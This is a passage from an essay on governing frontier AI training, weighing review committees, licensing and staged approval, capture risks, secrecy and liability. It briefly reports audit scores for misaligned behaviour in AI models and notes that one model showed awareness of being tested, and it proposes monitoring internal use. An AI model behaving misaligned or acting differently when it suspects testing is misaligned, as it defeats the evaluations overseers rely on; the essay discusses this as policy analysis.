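The obvious drawback of review is delay. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. China's two reviews could add about two months. But companies plan large runs months ahead, and much of a review could happen while they prepared the data and waited for chips. A rule that applied to every American developer would also leave their order in the race roughly unchanged. Delay does more harm when a company wants to retrain a model to fix a fault, so any scheme would need a fast route for those cases.

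A badly aimed rule could increase the risk. Kaplan argues that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits, the score for misaligned behaviour was 3.19 for the small Claude Haiku 5.5 and 2.67 for the much stronger Fable 5.2. He concedes that this evidence is preliminary, since Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. His company has an interest in the answer, but a committee would still be wise to examine reinforcement learning as closely as pretraining.

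Developers or the government could capture the committee. Members may have worked for developers or hope to, and the Common Rule's remedy of excluding anyone with a conflict from the review might leave nobody who understands the subject. The government could also use the committee to refuse models whose politics it dislikes, for example by applying a criterion like China's public order. Fixed terms, public funding, a narrow list of catastrophic risks and an appeal to a court would each help, though a determined government could get around most of them.

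A committee would also have to work largely in secret, because a training plan contains information that rivals and hostile states would want. Without some disclosure, the public could judge the committee only by its conclusions. NHS England publishes its data advisers' minutes with confidential parts left out, and a training committee could publish its votes, conditions and general reasons in the same way. That would give outsiders less information than they had when they examined CommonPool, but more than they get from most ethics committees.

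The hardest objection is that someone else will train the model anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he puts the American lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A national committee that refused a run outright would therefore gain only months. That time would be useful for fixing a security hole or finishing a set of tests, but it is too short for the long slowdown Lifland wants, which is why he thinks an agreement with China is necessary. Such an agreement would need a way to check compliance, and counting chips will become a poorer way to do it if capable models take less and less computing.

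These objections count more against a committee that tries to decide whether a model should ever exist than against one that decides whether a company is ready to train it. A committee ruling on a model's existence would have to forecast its abilities, which nobody can yet do well, while one judging the company's readiness could examine its security measures, logs, test plans and the behaviour of its previous model.

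### Licences and staged approval

Under licensing, a regulator approves the developer after checking its security, staff and procedures, lets it train within certain conditions, and inspects it from time to time. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the US Senate a licensing agency for the most capable models. Under staged approval, the regulator decides on each model in steps. American nuclear regulators have long used a version of this, with one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Drug trials also proceed in stages, from a few volunteers to many.

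For a frontier model, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | What reviewers can know by then | What they could require |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | Security, data plans, the last model's record | Better protection of parameters; agreed stopping rules |
| After pretraining | Loss, early tests of dangerous knowledge | More safeguards before reinforcement learning |
| Before internal use | Test results, with doubts about test awareness | Monitoring; limits on what agents may reach |
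| Before release | Outside tests, incidents during internal use | Restricted access, or no release |
| After release | Actual misuse and accidents | Changes or withdrawal from service |

Staging handles timing better than a single decision because reviewers can take up each question once there is enough information to answer it. It also covers internal use. Amodei has suggested holding a new internal model back from AI research for some days after training while people assess it, which would fit the third stage. But each stage could add delay, and companies may not train in distinct steps. As in China, it could be unclear what counts as a single project, for example when a company updates a model every week.

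A licence covers all of a company's training, so the developer gains little by splitting a run or staying just below 10²⁶ operations. But revoking a licence could ruin the company and cut off millions of customers, so a regulator might tolerate a long series of smaller failures first. Refusing approval at one stage affects only one model, so a regulator could do so more readily.

Licensing and staged approval can work together. A licence could require a developer to have outside evaluators on site and to report every large training run. Staged approval could then apply only to models that the evaluators expected to go well beyond the last one. At each stage, reviewers would extend the approval if they had seen the evidence they asked for, and the approval would lapse if the company withheld that evidence. That would give the evaluators the authority METR lacks. Boards like those Llopis and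 his colleagues propose could use earlier decisions to judge how far a new model goes beyond its predecessor.

Approval should not excuse a developer who causes harm through carelessness. Amodei argues that companies should remain liable for such harm even if they have complied with the law, and that states should be free in most areas to go further than a federal bill. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Anthropic's own October draft would have overridden several state laws on frontier AI. Liability alone would not be enough in the worst cases, since no company could pay for the damage of a pandemic, but it gives a licensed developer a reason to act on dangers that the reviewers missed.

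Ordinary ethics committees would still have a smaller role in reviewing frontier training. Developers may train on their users' conversations and pay people to read violent or abusive text. Ethics committees could ask whether those users had a real choice and whether those workers can stop without losing their pay, questions they have asked about research for decades. A body focused on biological weapons and the theft of model parameters would probably not get round to these questions.
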